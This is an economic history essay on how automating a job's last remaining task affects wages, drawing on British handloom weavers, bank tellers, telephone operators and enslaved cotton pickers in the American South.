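Inventors and firms have a particular reason to automate a job's last human task. Imas gives the example of a task that costs $10 million to automate. The firm must keep employing someone if a person still does nineteen other tasks in the job, but it saves the whole wage if this is the only task left.

Suppose a firm employs 100 people in the job at $100,000 a year each. If the job has twenty tasks that take equal time, automating one frees at most 5% of their hours, worth $500,000 a year. A $10 million investment in automating that task would take at least twenty years to pay for itself. If the same task is the last one left to automate and all 100 people still work on it, the firm saves $10 million a year and recovers its investment in one year.

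This works against the rising barrier that Gans and Goldfarb describe. The last task is the hardest to automate well, but it also justifies the largest budget. Which effect is stronger varies by job. A large budget may soon lead to the automation of a task that is merely expensive to automate, but it helps little if nobody knows how to build the machine.

Imas concludes that jobs built around a few core tasks are at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest. His main example is long-haul trucking. About 3 million Americans drive trucks, many of them in their fifties and without a college degree. In his account, other people mostly handle the logistics and loading, so the driver's job is to get the truck safely from one place to another. Aurora Innovation and Kodiak Robotics already run driverless trucks on limited routes. A management consultant, by contrast, has at least seven or eight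 distinct tasks, from data analysis to winning over the client. Exposure indices rank the consultant as far more exposed, but a single reliable machine could eliminate the driver's whole job.

The comparison is persuasive about incentives but treats driving as one task. Whether a job has one task or several depends partly on what machines can do. If trucks can drive themselves on highways but not in cities, driving is two tasks, and cheaper long-distance freight could even raise demand for drivers who cover the last few miles.

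### A long rise and a sudden fall

A job's pay can rise while the reason to automate it grows, so the job can gain value for years and then lose it abruptly. One reader commented under Imas's post that this is the message to white-collar workers.

The cloth mill shows how this can happen even when machines improve at a steady rate. Suppose a power loom already exists when the spinning machine arrives, but it costs $20 per cloth to run, and this cost falls by 20% a year. For the first three years the loom makes no difference, because a weaver costs at most $9 per cloth. In the fourth year the loom's cost drops to $8.19, and from then on it caps what a weaver can earn per cloth. By the eleventh year the cap is $1.72, less than she earned before any machine arrived.

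The loom improved as fast in the first three years as it did later, but weavers' pay gave no sign of it. For someone deciding whether to learn the trade, the cost of the loom is a better guide than weavers' wages. An apprentice who starts in the third year, attracted by $9 an hour, and trains for five years will qualify when weavers can earn at most $3.36 an hour.

Weavers' pay falls even more sharply if no loom exists until someone pays to develop it. Their high pay may persuade an inventor to try, and the first loom to reach the market may already cost far less than $9 per cloth. Pay could then drop in a single step, as quickly as mills could install the looms.

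Wages do not always fall suddenly. Firms may take years to replace equipment, and workers with other scarce skills can leave before their pay drops far. Saturated demand also tends to lower wages slowly when productivity grows slowly, as it did in cotton. An abrupt loss is most plausible where a machine can do the whole remaining job, firms can copy it cheaply, and the workers have no comparable jobs to move to.

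### What can protect high pay, and at whose expense

Scarce skill keeps newcomers out. A task that takes ten years to learn can command high pay for at least ten years if demand lasts and no machine can do it. Customers pay higher prices as a result, and people who cannot afford the training cannot enter the work. Scarcity does not protect against invention, however, because high pay makes a machine worth developing.

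**Licensing** can keep out newcomers who could do the work. Acemoglu and Restrepo treat licensing rules as one source of rents, and in their model firms employ too few people in jobs with high rents. The people who miss out take less productive jobs. A licence that only restricts which people may do a task raises the cost of human work, which makes a machine more attractive. The law protects the job from machines only if it requires a person to do it. Customers then keep paying for human work after a cheaper method exists, and less senior colleagues may still lose their jobs, as in Gans's model of task bundles.

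**Unions** can secure workers a larger share of what a bottleneck task earns. If a union bargains over pay alone, the firm hires fewer people and has more reason to automate, as with a licence. Acemoglu and Restrepo note an exception when the bargain also covers employment, since the two sides can then agree on an efficient number of jobs. Such a deal might let the firm install the machine in return for keeping or compensating the workers, though it would leave out people who never got one of those jobs.

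A minimum wage involves a similar trade-off for workers who have no bottleneck to exploit. In Acemoglu and Loebbing's simulation, a US minimum of $16 an hour raises pay at the bottom but lowers total employment, output and pay at the top. A minimum wage also makes machines more likely to take over low-skill tasks.

Technical difficulty is the only one of these protections that directly stops a machine from doing the work, and neither workers nor governments have much control over it. It also reduces output, which leaves everyone else worse off, as when twenty weavers limit the mill to 20 cloths an hour. An occupation can also be temporarily safe because it is too small to justify the cost of a specialized machine, but that protection weakens when one general-purpose system can learn the work of many small occupations at little extra cost.

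## Cotton spinning and handloom weaving in Britain, 1760–1840

British cotton manufacturers mechanised spinning first and weaving second, as in the hypothetical mill. Handloom weavers' pay rose after spinning was mechanised and had collapsed by the time weaving was fully mechanised. But the collapse began long before power looms were common, so power looms explain only part of it.

### How spinning became cheap

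In 1770 most cotton cloth was still made in cottages. In *Origin of the New System of Manufacture* (1828), William Radcliffe recalled from his childhood in a weaving family that it took six to eight people to prepare and spin enough yarn for one weaver.

The traditional account begins with an improvement to the handloom, the fly-shuttle, which John Kay patented in 1733. It let weavers work faster, so they ran short of yarn, and inventors responded with spinning machines. Acemoglu and Johnson give a brief version of this account, but the timing fits it only loosely, since some thirty years passed between Kay's patent and the first of the famous spinning machines.

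If yarn was the bottleneck, spinners' wages should have risen, but Humphries and Schneider's *Spinning the Industrial Revolution* finds that they did not rise in the eighteenth century. It concludes that wages cannot explain the invention of the machines. It also finds that the merchants who supplied the fibre could act as a cartel and hold wages down, so yarn may have been scarce without spinners gaining from it. *Stranded spinsters* (2018), also by Humphries and Schneider, suggests that another motive for mechanising was that merchants could only occasionally check the pace and quality of work in other people's homes.

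The historian John Styles dates James Hargreaves's spinning jenny to 1764–6, Richard Arkwright's water frame to 1769 and Samuel Crompton's mule, which combined the principles of both, to 1779. Acemoglu and Johnson report that spinning 100 pounds of cotton took over 50,000 hours in the early 1700s. It took 2,000 hours with the mule in 1780, 1,000 with a larger mule around 1790, and 300 with power-assisted mules around 1795.

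The starting figure of 500 hours a pound probably refers to very fine yarn. At that rate, eight people each working 60 hours a week would together have spun less than a pound a week, far too little to supply a loom weaving ordinary cloth. The later figures describe the best machines of their day, which not every mill had. *After the great inventions* (Maw et al., 2021) cites estimates that spinning's value added, adjusted for inflation, dropped steeply from the late 1780s to the early 1800s and then dropped again in the 1820s. Improvements to the machines therefore mattered as well as the original inventions.

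### The weavers' best years

Cheap yarn lowered the price of cloth, and buyers at home and abroad wanted a lot of it. Cotton grew from about 1% of British GDP in the early 1780s to 7–8% in 1811–13. Every yard still had to be woven by hand on a loom, so weaving became the bottleneck task.

Radcliffe called the years from 1788 to 1803 the golden age of the trade. Families added windows to barns and cart-houses and put looms in them, and builders put up new weavers' cottages that filled at once. Chapman (1904), in *The Lancashire Cotton Industry*, quotes a witness who remembered weaving muslin, a fine cotton cloth, as "the trade of a gentleman". Some muslin weavers took coaches and wore top boots and ruffled shirts when they delivered their finished work.

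A parliamentary committee of 1835 put weavers' weekly pay in 1797–1804 at just under 27 shillings. (A shilling was 12 pence, and a pound was 20 shillings.) Popular accounts often give 40 shillings for a four-day week, which is doubtful as an average. Radcliffe mentions 40 shillings a week, but as the lowest of several sums that whole families brought home. Chapman's evidence includes cambric weavers on 36 shillings a week and some weavers who earned about £100 a year, or 38 shillings a week, but they wove the finest cloth.

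Even 27 shillings was a large increase on the 8 shillings to 10 shillings and sixpence that Radcliffe remembered weavers earning in 1770. It was between two and a half and just over three times as much, though part of the rise was inflation. Farm and building wages rose by 60–70% between the 1770s and the 1800s, which only roughly kept up with prices. Relative to these workers, weavers gained about 50–100%. This comparison relies on one man's memory of one township, but it gives a better idea of the gain than the 40-shilling figure does.

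The gains of the golden age also went mainly to weavers of fine cloth, whose work few people could do. By 1793, a local diarist wrote that weavers of fustian, a coarse cloth, could hardly earn the necessities of life around Oldham. Chapman thinks that the fashion for fine goods reduced demand for coarse ones, and that weavers who failed at delicate work fell back on coarse weaving, which anyone could learn quickly.

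### The hand spinners

The spinning machines put far more people out of work than the power loom later did. Schneider, in *A Historical Episode of Job-Destroying Technology*, estimates that around 1770 about 700,000 people, or 8% of the British population, spun cotton, wool or flax by hand. Nearly all were women, with some children. *Technological unemployment in the British industrial revolution* (2023), a working paper, estimates that up to 20% of all women and children were hand spinners. Machines replaced the cotton spinners first, then those who spun wool and flax.

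In Radcliffe's account, each spinner earned only 1 to 3 shillings a week. But six to eight people supplied each loom, so spinning brought in 6 to 24 shillings a week per loom, while the weaver earned about 10. In a household that did both kinds of work, much of the weaver's later raise only replaced lost spinning income. Radcliffe thought that his district had gained little by 1788, because the losses of families who stopped spinning by hand offset what other families earned from the machines. Parish relief for people who could not find work, which he said had been unknown there, began to appear.

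Historians long described this stage as nearly painless. Acemoglu and Johnson quote a 1919 history in which J. L. and Barbara Hammond wrote that growing trade soon absorbed the displaced spinners and weaving offered work to any who were left over. This may fairly describe Lancashire after 1788, but it cannot be true of the whole country. The number of handloom weavers in cotton rose by 132,000 between 1788 and 1820. Even if every new weaver had been a spinner, they would account for less than a fifth of the 700,000.

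Most spinners also could not follow the work into the factories. Mill pay in the 1790s was probably about twice what hand spinners had typically earned. But Humphries and Schneider point out that the hand spinners lived all over Britain, while the mills clustered first on fast rivers and later in a few towns. A farm labourer's wife in East Anglia could not easily move to Lancashire, where the work might not have suited her and the mill might not have employed her husband. By 1851, less than 1% of the population worked in factory jobs that the new spinning technology had directly created, and more than half of those workers were men and boys.

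There are no unemployment statistics for the period, so Schneider compares descriptions of local work. Around 1770, the travel writer Arthur Young reported spinning in more than half of the places for which he gave information. In 1834, a government survey about poverty received answers from 1,563 parishes. Of these, 34% reported little or irregular work for women, and 14% reported none. Of the places that appear in both sources, over 40% had spinning around 1770, and none reported it in the 1830s.

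This is good evidence that the work disappeared and that comparable work did not replace it everywhere. It is weaker evidence about how much of the later unemployment the machines caused, because crop farms were also hiring fewer people. Many women had spun in the months when farms did not need them, so they lost part of their yearly income rather than a full-time job.

### Did the weaving shortage produce the power loom?

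The usual story of the power loom comes from its inventor, the clergyman Edmund Cartwright, whose account Richard Guest (1823) reprints in *The Steam Loom*. At Matlock in the summer of 1784, Cartwright met some Manchester men who were discussing Arkwright's machines. One of them predicted that once Arkwright's patent expired, mills would spin so much cotton that no one could find enough hands to weave it. Cartwright suggested a weaving machine, and the others told him it was impossible. He had never seen anyone weave, but he hired a carpenter and a smith and patented his first loom in April 1785.

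If the story is accurate, Cartwright was responding to a forecast of a shortage, four years before Radcliffe's golden age began. The story is open to some doubt because he told it much later, and his first patent describes a machine for weaving several cloths at once, which is more ambitious than the idea he remembered. He also admitted that his first loom took two strong men to work, and that they could keep it going only for a short time.

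An expected shortage may well have led Cartwright to try, but his loom did not work well enough to sell. His own mill at Doncaster failed. A Manchester factory that used his design from about 1790 soon burned down, and Chapman doubts that its owners lost much. One serious problem was that the operator had to stop the loom repeatedly to dress the warp (treat the lengthwise threads before weaving them). In 1803 and 1804, Radcliffe and a mechanic named Thomas Johnson solved this with a machine that dressed the whole warp in advance.

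By then weavers' pay had begun to fall, which made the power loom less attractive to manufacturers. In 1819, one writer on the trade was still unsure whether the labour saved would cover the cost of the power and machinery. Manufacturers had a strong reason to want a power loom in the 1790s, when weavers' pay was high, but they did not get one until that pay was much lower.

### Pay and numbers after 1800

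The main series for weavers' pay is G. H. Wood's, published in 1910 and used by Acemoglu and Johnson. In 1806, handloom weavers earned 240 pence (20 shillings) a week, about twice what cotton factory workers earned. By 1820, weavers earned 99 pence, while factory pay had risen only from 121 pence to 124. Because most cotton workers were still handloom weavers, average pay in the industry fell from 200 pence to 108 while its output grew fast.

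There were 108,000 handloom weavers in 1788. The table combines later counts with the 1835 committee's pay figures, which Chapman also reports. The food column gives the average amount of flour, oatmeal, potatoes or meat a week's pay could buy.

| Years | Weekly pay | Food it could buy | Handloom weavers | Power looms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1797–1804 | 26s 8d | 281 lb | 164,000 (1801) | Early trials |
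| 1804–11 | 20s | 238 lb | 184,000 (1806) | No count |
| 1811–18 | 14s 7d | 131 lb | 212,000 (1813) | 2,400 (1813) |
| 1818–25 | 8s 9d | 108 lb | 240,000 (1820) | 14,150 (1820) |
| 1825–32 | 6s 4d | 83 lb | 240,000 (1831) | 55,500 (1829) |
| 1832–34 | 5s 6d | 83 lb | 213,000 (1833) | 100,000 (1833) |

These figures are uncertain. Employers paid weavers by the piece, so the weekly wages depend on estimates of how much a typical weaver produced. As rates fell, weavers seem to have worked longer, up to 14 or 16 hours a day by the 1830s, so their hourly pay must have fallen even faster than the weekly wages in the table. Bythell warns in *The Handloom Weavers* that the early employment counts are unreliable, although he accepts a peak of 200,000 to 250,000 weavers.

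Much of the evidence also comes from parliamentary inquiries held in response to weavers' petitions for help, so witnesses had a reason to exaggerate. However, people with no sympathy for the weavers described the same decline. Separate figures from near Colne, in Lancashire, show the weekly earnings of a weaving family of six falling from 52 shillings in 1814 to 12 in 1833.

How far real pay fell depends on the starting point. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that by 1820 it was about a quarter of its golden-age level, an estimate that seems to rely on the 40-shilling figure. The committee's figures for pay and food prices give a little over a third. Between 1806 and 1820, real pay more than halved on either of the two leading price indices, which are by the economic historians Robert Allen and Gregory Clark.

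Weavers' earnings also varied widely around the averages. A government commission that began work in 1839 found some weavers who still earned 20 to 28 shillings a week, because their cloth required unusual skill or a combination of skill and strength.

### Why pay fell before the power loom spread

The price of weaving a 24-yard piece of cambric fell from 31 shillings and sixpence in 1800 to 12 shillings in 1820. There were too few power looms to explain the first half of this decline, although Acemoglu and Johnson present the weavers mainly as victims of automation.

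Guest calculated that a factory with 200 power looms wove as much as 875 handlooms, many of which women and children worked for part of the day. At that rate, the 2,400 power looms of 1813 did the work of about 10,500 handlooms, or roughly 5% of what the country's 212,000 handloom weavers could do. This is probably too high, since the looms of 1813 were worse than those Guest saw ten years later. Yet by the committee's figures, average pay in 1811–18 was already 45% lower than in 1797–1804.

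By 1820 power looms could weave about a quarter as much cloth as all the handloom weavers, and by 1829 about the same amount. Guest counted "not less than ten thousand" power looms in 1823, which is lower than the usual count, so the machines may have become important even later. Chapman dates serious competition from power looms to 1812 at the earliest, and to well after that in many places.

Newcomers best explain the early fall in weavers' wages. Bythell describes weaving as easy to learn and cheap to take up at home, and it attracted thousands of people, including many former spinners. *The Industrial Revolution*, an older history, adds that competition from Irish immigrants was severe in the west of Scotland. The number of weavers nearly doubled between 1788 and 1813.

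Newcomers to weaving had enough yarn to work with. Imports of raw cotton grew by about 40% between 1801 and 1811, faster than the number of weavers, though Britain exported some of the yarn. But in a trade that almost anyone can enter, pay tends towards what newcomers could earn elsewhere, however much cloth people buy. In the 1810s, a farm labourer earned about 140 pence for a six-day week, and a cotton factory worker about 120. Weavers' pay was heading towards that level before the power loom had much effect.

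The entry of new weavers cannot easily explain why pay kept falling. After 1815 weavers earned less than factory workers, and by 1830 they earned 75 pence a week, little more than half a farm labourer's pay. Some of the gap may be because many weavers were women and children, but people with a free choice of work would not have kept joining a trade that paid so little. Pay this low suggests both that demand for hand weaving had weakened and that weavers had trouble leaving.

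**War and bad trade** also lowered weavers' pay, but they contributed more to the falls in particular years than to the long decline. Britain was at war with France for most of the period from 1793 to 1815, and the growth of cotton imports slowed from about 320% in the 1780s to 67% in the 1790s and 40% in the 1800s. This left less extra work for the many new weavers to share. But as Chapman argues, the weavers' distress grew worse after the war ended in 1815. Imports nearly doubled between 1811 and 1821, and some of the largest pay cuts came in the peacetime years of 1816, 1817, 1826 and 1829.

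Weavers and manufacturers often blamed small employers for falling wages. A man with a little credit could buy yarn, give it out to weavers and sell the cloth at whatever price he could get. A Bolton witness told Parliament in 1808 that these newcomers sold below cost and forced established firms to cut wages. Such underselling can explain a sudden wage cut, but firms that sell at a loss soon go bankrupt, and their rivals still have to find weavers. Underselling could keep pay low for decades only because weavers had few other choices. Weavers also had little bargaining power, since the law forbade them to combine. When 10,000 of them went on strike in 1813, the police intervened and strikers went to prison.

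The power loom probably became the main influence on handloom weavers' pay during the 1820s. Guest wrote in 1823 that a fifteen-year-old with two power looms could weave three and a half times as much as a very good hand weaver. A later estimate for the mid-1820s put the figure at up to fifteen times a cottage weaver's output. As in the mill example, the machine's cost now limited what manufacturers would pay for plain cloth woven by hand.

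Handloom weavers' pay could fall even where power looms were little used. In 1834 power looms were still of little use for the kinds of cloth made in Bolton, where there were 7,000 to 8,000 handloom weavers and only 733 people working power looms. The price for weaving one kind of cloth there fell from 29 shillings in 1797 to 5 shillings and sixpence in 1834. The most likely reason is that more weavers crowded into this work, including some who had lost their plain weaving to the machines.

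Competition from other workers eroded much of the weavers' wage gain before machines eliminated the rest. The British case is therefore stronger evidence that partial automation can raise pay than that automating the last task lowers it.

### Why the weavers stayed

By 1820 a cotton factory worker earned a quarter more than a handloom weaver, yet the number of weavers did not start to fall until the 1830s. The economic historian David Landes attributed this to the weavers' obstinacy and love of independence. Weavers could choose their hours and work at home with their families. E. P. Thompson, the historian of the English working class, wrote that a weaver who entered a mill fell from a "self-motivated man" to a servant.

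Until the 1820s there were too few factory jobs for handloom weavers to move into, though independence surely mattered too. Employment in cotton factories, including the spinning mills, grew by only 36,000 between 1806 and 1820, when there were 240,000 handloom weavers. Bythell found that few weavers left until factory work of all kinds expanded in the 1820s.

The new factory jobs also went to different people. Chapman reports that nearly all the first power-loom weavers were women, helped by children, and that in 1824 the factories usually employed men only as dressers, who prepared the warps. A handloom weaver's daughter might therefore find work in a mill when he could not.

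Poverty made it harder to leave cotton weaving. Whole villages switched to linen, but some weavers could not spare the few days needed to learn the work or the 20 shillings to refit a loom, which was more than three weeks' pay in 1830. Chapman adds that the most alert weavers left for other trades while people who could hardly find work elsewhere came in, so part of the fall in average pay reflects a change in who the weavers were.

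### When wages recovered elsewhere

Workers in other trades waited a long time to share in the gains. Acemoglu and Johnson conclude that real wages across the economy hardly rose before the 1820s and probably did not turn upward until the 1830s. Money wages in coal mining, which was expanding quickly, were about the same in 1822 as in 1800.

The date of the recovery depends on which prices historians use. They broadly agree about money wages, but Clark finds that real wages rose by 51% between 1815 and 1851, while Allen finds 25%. On Clark's figures, other workers were gaining while the weavers' pay collapsed. Acemoglu and Johnson prefer Allen's index, partly because it combines the strengths of earlier ones. Historians mostly agree that real wages grew steadily from the mid or late 1830s, although crowding and disease kept living conditions in the cities very bad for longer.

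Acemoglu and Johnson credit the lasting improvement to voting rights, trade unions and new tasks, first on the railways and later in engineering, maintenance and clerical work. Cotton factory workers waited even longer, as their real pay rose little between 1820 and about 1850. By 1850 only 40,000 handloom weavers were left, and one who had started at twenty in 1800, when the trade still paid well, would have been seventy.

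## Bank tellers, telephone operators and cotton pickers

Handloom weavers earned higher wages for about fifteen years before newcomers, and later power looms, erased the gain. Machines also took over one task from American bank tellers, telephone operators and cotton pickers and left the rest to people. The remaining work lasted longer than the weavers' high wages did, from about thirty years to a century and a half, but it is much less clear that the workers were paid more for it.

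### Cash machines and bank branches

In the 1950s a city bank branch might employ two dozen tellers, who took deposits, cashed cheques and handed out money. Conversable Economist's *ATMs and a Rising Number of Bank Tellers* (2015) dates the first American cash machine, or ATM, to 1969. Customers were wary at first, but the machines worked at night, and each transaction cost the bank 27 cents at a machine, compared with $1.07 with a teller. The number of machines per million Americans rose from 31 in 1975 to 1,135 in 2000, according to David Oks's *Why ATMs didn't kill bank teller jobs, but the iPhone did* (2026).

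Bessen's 2015 book *Learning by Doing* made bank tellers a famous example of workers whose jobs survived automation. After ATMs arrived, the number of tellers in the average branch fell from 21 to about 13. Autor, following Bessen, puts the fall at more than a third between 1988 and 2004, and says the number of urban branches grew by more than 40% over the same period. Branches with fewer tellers cost less to run, so banks could afford to open more of them. The remaining tellers spent less time counting cash and more time selling credit cards, loans and investments.

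If each branch has 13 tellers instead of 21 and there are 40% more branches, there are about 87 tellers for every 100 before. The new branches made up for most of the loss but not all of it, so these figures don't show that the machines created teller jobs, though people often cite them as if they did.

The number of tellers grew slightly, from 500,000 in 1985 to 527,000 in 2002, while the number of cash machines rose from 60,000 to 352,000, according to Econlife's *Creative Destruction From ATMs* (2015). Teller numbers had grown faster earlier, when the machines were still fairly rare. *Automated Teller Machine*, from the University of Michigan's Ford School, puts the number of tellers in 1970 at just under 300,000. Autor also attributes the new branches partly to deregulation, which let banks open more of them. Cheaper branches and looser rules probably kept the number of tellers roughly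 steady.

None of these accounts shows that tellers earned more as the machines spread. A large raise would have been surprising, because the job required only a high school diploma and about a month of training. As in plain weaving, newcomers could have entered the occupation quickly if the remaining work had started to pay well.

### Why teller jobs disappeared after 2010

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 560,000 tellers in 2010 and then projected 567,300 for 2020, although it warned that online and mobile banking would reduce demand. By 2025 there were 339,200, 39% fewer than in 2010, and the Bureau projects a further fall of 13% by 2035 on its *Tellers* page.

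Oks attributes the decline in bank teller jobs to the iPhone rather than the cash machine. The cash machine did only part of a teller's job, and banks could find other uses for tellers as long as customers still came into branches. Banking apps removed most of the reasons to come in.

His evidence starts with the timing. The number of full-time tellers fell from 332,000 in 2010 to 235,000 in 2016 and 164,000 in 2022. The financial crisis does not explain this decline, since teller employment was about the same in 2010 as in 2007. Branches per person peaked in 2009 and have since fallen by nearly 30%, mostly in wealthier areas, where people were more likely to adopt digital banking early. The concentration in wealthier areas is stronger evidence than the timing, since many other things also changed after 2009.

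Branch closures cannot explain the first part of the decline, however. Brookings' *Not all robots take your job, some become your co-worker* reports slightly more bank branches in 2017 than in 2007, so the loss of nearly 100,000 full-time tellers by 2016 must have come mainly from having fewer tellers at each branch. That still fits Oks's account, because he also reports that branch visits dropped sharply in the 2010s.

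Other causes probably contributed too:

- Online banking on home computers dates from the 1990s. It did not stop teller numbers from holding up until 2010, but it may have prepared customers to do without a branch.
- Bank mergers can lead to closures when the merged bank has two branches on the same street. They do not explain why the branches that stayed open needed fewer tellers.
- Deregulation may have left the country with more branches than it needed, some of which would have closed anyway.
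- The pandemic brought a further collapse in teller jobs, and they never recovered.

Oks does not estimate how much each of these mattered. He also draws too sharp a contrast between automating a task and making it irrelevant, because task automation continues inside branches. The bureau expects newer cash machines to issue debit cards and detect counterfeit notes, and video kiosks to let one teller serve customers at several locations.

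Tellers' median pay rose from $24,100 in May 2010 to $43,030 in May 2025, an increase of 79%, while consumer prices rose by a little under half. The typical teller therefore earned about a fifth more in real terms, while the number of tellers fell by almost two-fifths. Pay rose possibly because phones took over the simplest transactions and left tellers with harder work, as in Autor and Thompson's account of expertise. A general rise in pay for low-wage jobs could also produce these figures, which exclude everyone who lost a teller's job.

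Politicians have used the case to support opposite conclusions. In 2011, when the number of tellers was still near its peak, President Obama cited cash machines as an example of businesses managing with fewer workers. More recently, Vice President Vance told the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat that there were more tellers than when the ATM was created, and that they had "pretty good wages relative to other folks in the economy". But the median teller earns 16% less than the median American worker.

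Oks replies that there are now far fewer tellers than when the ATM was created. That seems wrong if the starting point is 1970, since the recent count of 339,200 is higher than the Ford School's figure for that year, though the two counts may define tellers differently. The main problem with Vance's example is that it leaves out the loss of more than 200,000 teller jobs since 2010. Schickling (2026), in *Vanguard Chief Economist*, still uses the comparison, describing AI and jobs as being in "an ATM phase".

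For a weaver in the hypothetical mill, the falling cost of the loom was a better warning than wages. A teller who watched the cash machine just as closely would have missed the main threat, which came from a device that nobody designed to replace tellers. Oks draws a similar lesson for AI, expecting little displacement while firms fit it into existing jobs and much more once they reorganise work around it.

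### From switchboards to dial telephones

In the early twentieth century, most Americans made a telephone call by asking an operator to connect them, which she did by plugging a wire into the right socket on a switchboard. Every existing subscriber might want to call each new one, so the number of possible connections grew faster than the number of subscribers. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) describes the switchboards as bottlenecks for AT&T, which ran most of the country's telephones. By the 1920s AT&T was the largest employer in the United States, and operators made up over half its workforce.

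Dial telephones let callers connect their own calls through switching equipment at the exchange. The technology dates from 1889, but AT&T installed its first dial telephones only in 1919 and converted its last exchange in 1978. The delay was partly because so much of the business depended on operators that AT&T had to change its equipment, prices, billing and customer service along with the switchboards.

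Price (2019), in *Goodbye, Operator*, thinks AT&T changed its mind mainly because wages rose steeply during and after the First World War. Feigenbaum and Gross credit the growth of the network. In their data, a city's population predicts whether it switched by 1940 far better than its income or the history of its operators' unions. This is good evidence about which cities switched first, but it cannot rule out Price's explanation of why AT&T started when it did, because a nationwide wage rise would have affected every city.

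### What happened to the operators

A later study, *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024), follows the operators and the young women who came after them. It uses the fact that similar cities often switched to dialling years apart. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924, but Lowell, a similar town ten miles away, didn't switch until 1939.

Feigenbaum and Gross collected the dates from company archives and 26,000 newspaper pages. They compared 261 cities of up to 100,000 people that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. Individual women are usually hard to trace because most changed their names when they married, so Feigenbaum and Gross used family trees that genealogists had built online to follow about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. They compared most of these operators with other working women of similar age and background in the same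 neighbourhood.

When a city adopted mechanical switching, the number of young women working there as operators fell by 50–80% almost immediately. Women who already had the job were 8 percentage points less likely to be operators ten years later, about a third below the usual rate. The second effect looks smaller partly because up to 40% of operators quit each year anyway.

Older operators lost the most. Those over 25 were about 7 percentage points less likely to have any job a decade later. Across all ages, those who still worked were in occupations that paid about 5% less than the occupations of comparable operators in other cities. The 5% figure is based on women's typical pay in each occupation, not on what each woman earned.

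Young women who entered the labour market later fared better. AT&T hired mostly young, white, American-born women, and the switch eliminated nearly 2% of the jobs this group held in a city. Yet the share of the group in work did not measurably fall. More of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses. Much of the growth in secretarial work came in industries that had not employed secretaries before, and Feigenbaum and Gross conclude that employers found new uses for the workers who had become available.

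The result is imprecise enough that, even at the 10% significance level, Feigenbaum and Gross cannot quite rule out a fall in employment as large as the loss of operators' jobs. Working women aged 16 to 20 also ended up in occupations that paid about 2% less on average. The adjustment was weaker in manufacturing cities and during the Great Depression, when fewer other employers were looking to hire young women.

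New jobs made up for the lost ones, but they mostly went to different people, as with the hand spinners. Feigenbaum and Gross find that the switch raised productivity only slightly, so it did little to create the new jobs. Callers now did part of the work themselves, like shoppers at a self-checkout.

### Why long-distance operators lasted longer

The new equipment connected local calls, but operators still handled long-distance calls, requests for information and emergencies, which were more complex and required more training and experience. In 1920, young, white, American-born women made up 69% of operators in the telephone industry. By 1940 they made up 28%, and the share of operators who were married had risen from 12% to 40%. The job had almost vanished for young people looking for work, though experienced long-distance operators could still have a career.

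Growing demand for telephone service kept the occupation large. By Price's count, which is higher than the census figures Feigenbaum and Gross use, the number of operators rose from about 178,000 in 1920 to 342,000 by mid-century. By 1940, 60% of AT&T's telephones already had dials.

The remaining operators may not have earned more for their scarcer skills. Their experience made them harder to replace, but AT&T ran nearly four-fifths of the country's telephones in the early 1930s, so few other telephone companies could compete to hire them.

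Forecasters expected the telephone operators' remaining work to last. Conversable Economist's *Telephone Switchboard Operators Rise and Fall* (2020) quotes an AT&T executive who foresaw customers dialling more long-distance calls themselves but thought the company would need as many operators, "perhaps more". By 1960 there were fewer than 250,000 operators. In 1964 the economist Elizabeth Faulkner Baker suggested that the decline might be nearing its end, because no machine in the foreseeable future could handle the variety of calls that operators did. AT&T installed its first permanent, fully electronic switching system a year later. About 40,000 operators remained in 1984, and the telecommunications industry employed 1,460 by 2019.

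Local operators had also done many things the dial could not. In the early decades they took messages, made wake-up calls, gave out sports scores and tracked people down around town. These tasks did not save the job, because once callers could connect themselves, they no longer spoke to an operator, just as bank customers with an app no longer met a teller.

### The cotton gin and the price of enslaved people

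The American South supplied most of the raw cotton for the spinning machines that transformed British textiles. Workers had to remove the seeds from the fibre before it could be spun. According to the Searchable Museum's *King Cotton*, a person could clean one pound a day by hand and fifty with the gin that Eli Whitney patented in 1793. That contrast may be too stark, since Olmstead and Rhode (2008), in *Biological Innovation and Productivity Growth in the Antebellum Cotton Economy*, cite research arguing that cleaning was a less severe bottleneck than is usually claimed.

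People still had to pick the cotton by hand, and on most plantations the pickers were enslaved. Between 1800 and 1860 cotton output grew about 46-fold, or 6.6% a year. The real price of cotton fell by only 0.5% a year, so demand nearly kept up with output.

Planters competed for pickers by paying one another more for human beings. If pickers had been free to choose their employers, planters would have had to compete by raising wages. Olmstead and Rhode report that the real price of an enslaved man of prime working age rose by 1.9% a year from 1804 to 1860, nearly tripling. This is better evidence than anything in the teller or operator cases that the remaining task became more valuable, but the people who did the task received none of the gain.

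Along with the gin, the 1808 ban on importing enslaved people contributed to the rise by limiting supply, according to PBS's *List & Inventory of Negroes on Plantation*. The same page gives an average price of $333 for a healthy young field hand in Virginia around 1800. Sutch's *Slave prices, value of the slave stock, and annual estimates* gives $520 for prime male field hands in New Orleans that year. Scarcity made life worse for many enslaved people, because gaps like this made it profitable to sell them south and west. PBS's *The Cotton Economy and Slavery* describes the forced migration of more than a million people.

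Most of the financial gain went to those who already owned enslaved people when the prices of enslaved people rose. Later buyers paid for much of the expected profit in advance, which may help explain why Bourne finds that slaveholders earned returns comparable to those on other assets. Just before the Civil War, the nearly 4 million enslaved people in the United States had a market value of $3.1–3.6 billion. Banks, shipping merchants and the British textile industry also profited from their work.

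Output per picker also rose, and slaveholders kept what the extra cotton earned. Olmstead and Rhode find in the records of 142 plantations that the amount a person picked in a day roughly quadrupled between 1801 and 1862. They attribute most of this to new varieties of cotton that were easier to pick, while the museum credits higher quotas and the whip. Both may have mattered, since better plants raised the amount a person could pick and violence could force people to pick it, but coercion alone is hard to reconcile with the plantation records.

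After emancipation, most pickers still did not receive the full value of their work. Many became sharecroppers, who farmed rented land in return for part of the crop. *Cotton Gin and the Expansion of Slavery* (Abbott, 2018) describes how landowners often cheated them and used debt and racial violence to keep them working. The gains from a bottleneck task go to whoever controls the labour, and landowners kept much of that control after slavery ended.

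### The mechanical cotton picker

Inventors began to patent mechanical cotton pickers in 1850. They took out more than 1,800 patents over the next hundred years, according to the Living History Farm's *Cotton Harvesting*. Planters had good reason to want a machine, but despite the money and effort spent, inventors took nearly a century to build one that worked well enough to sell widely.

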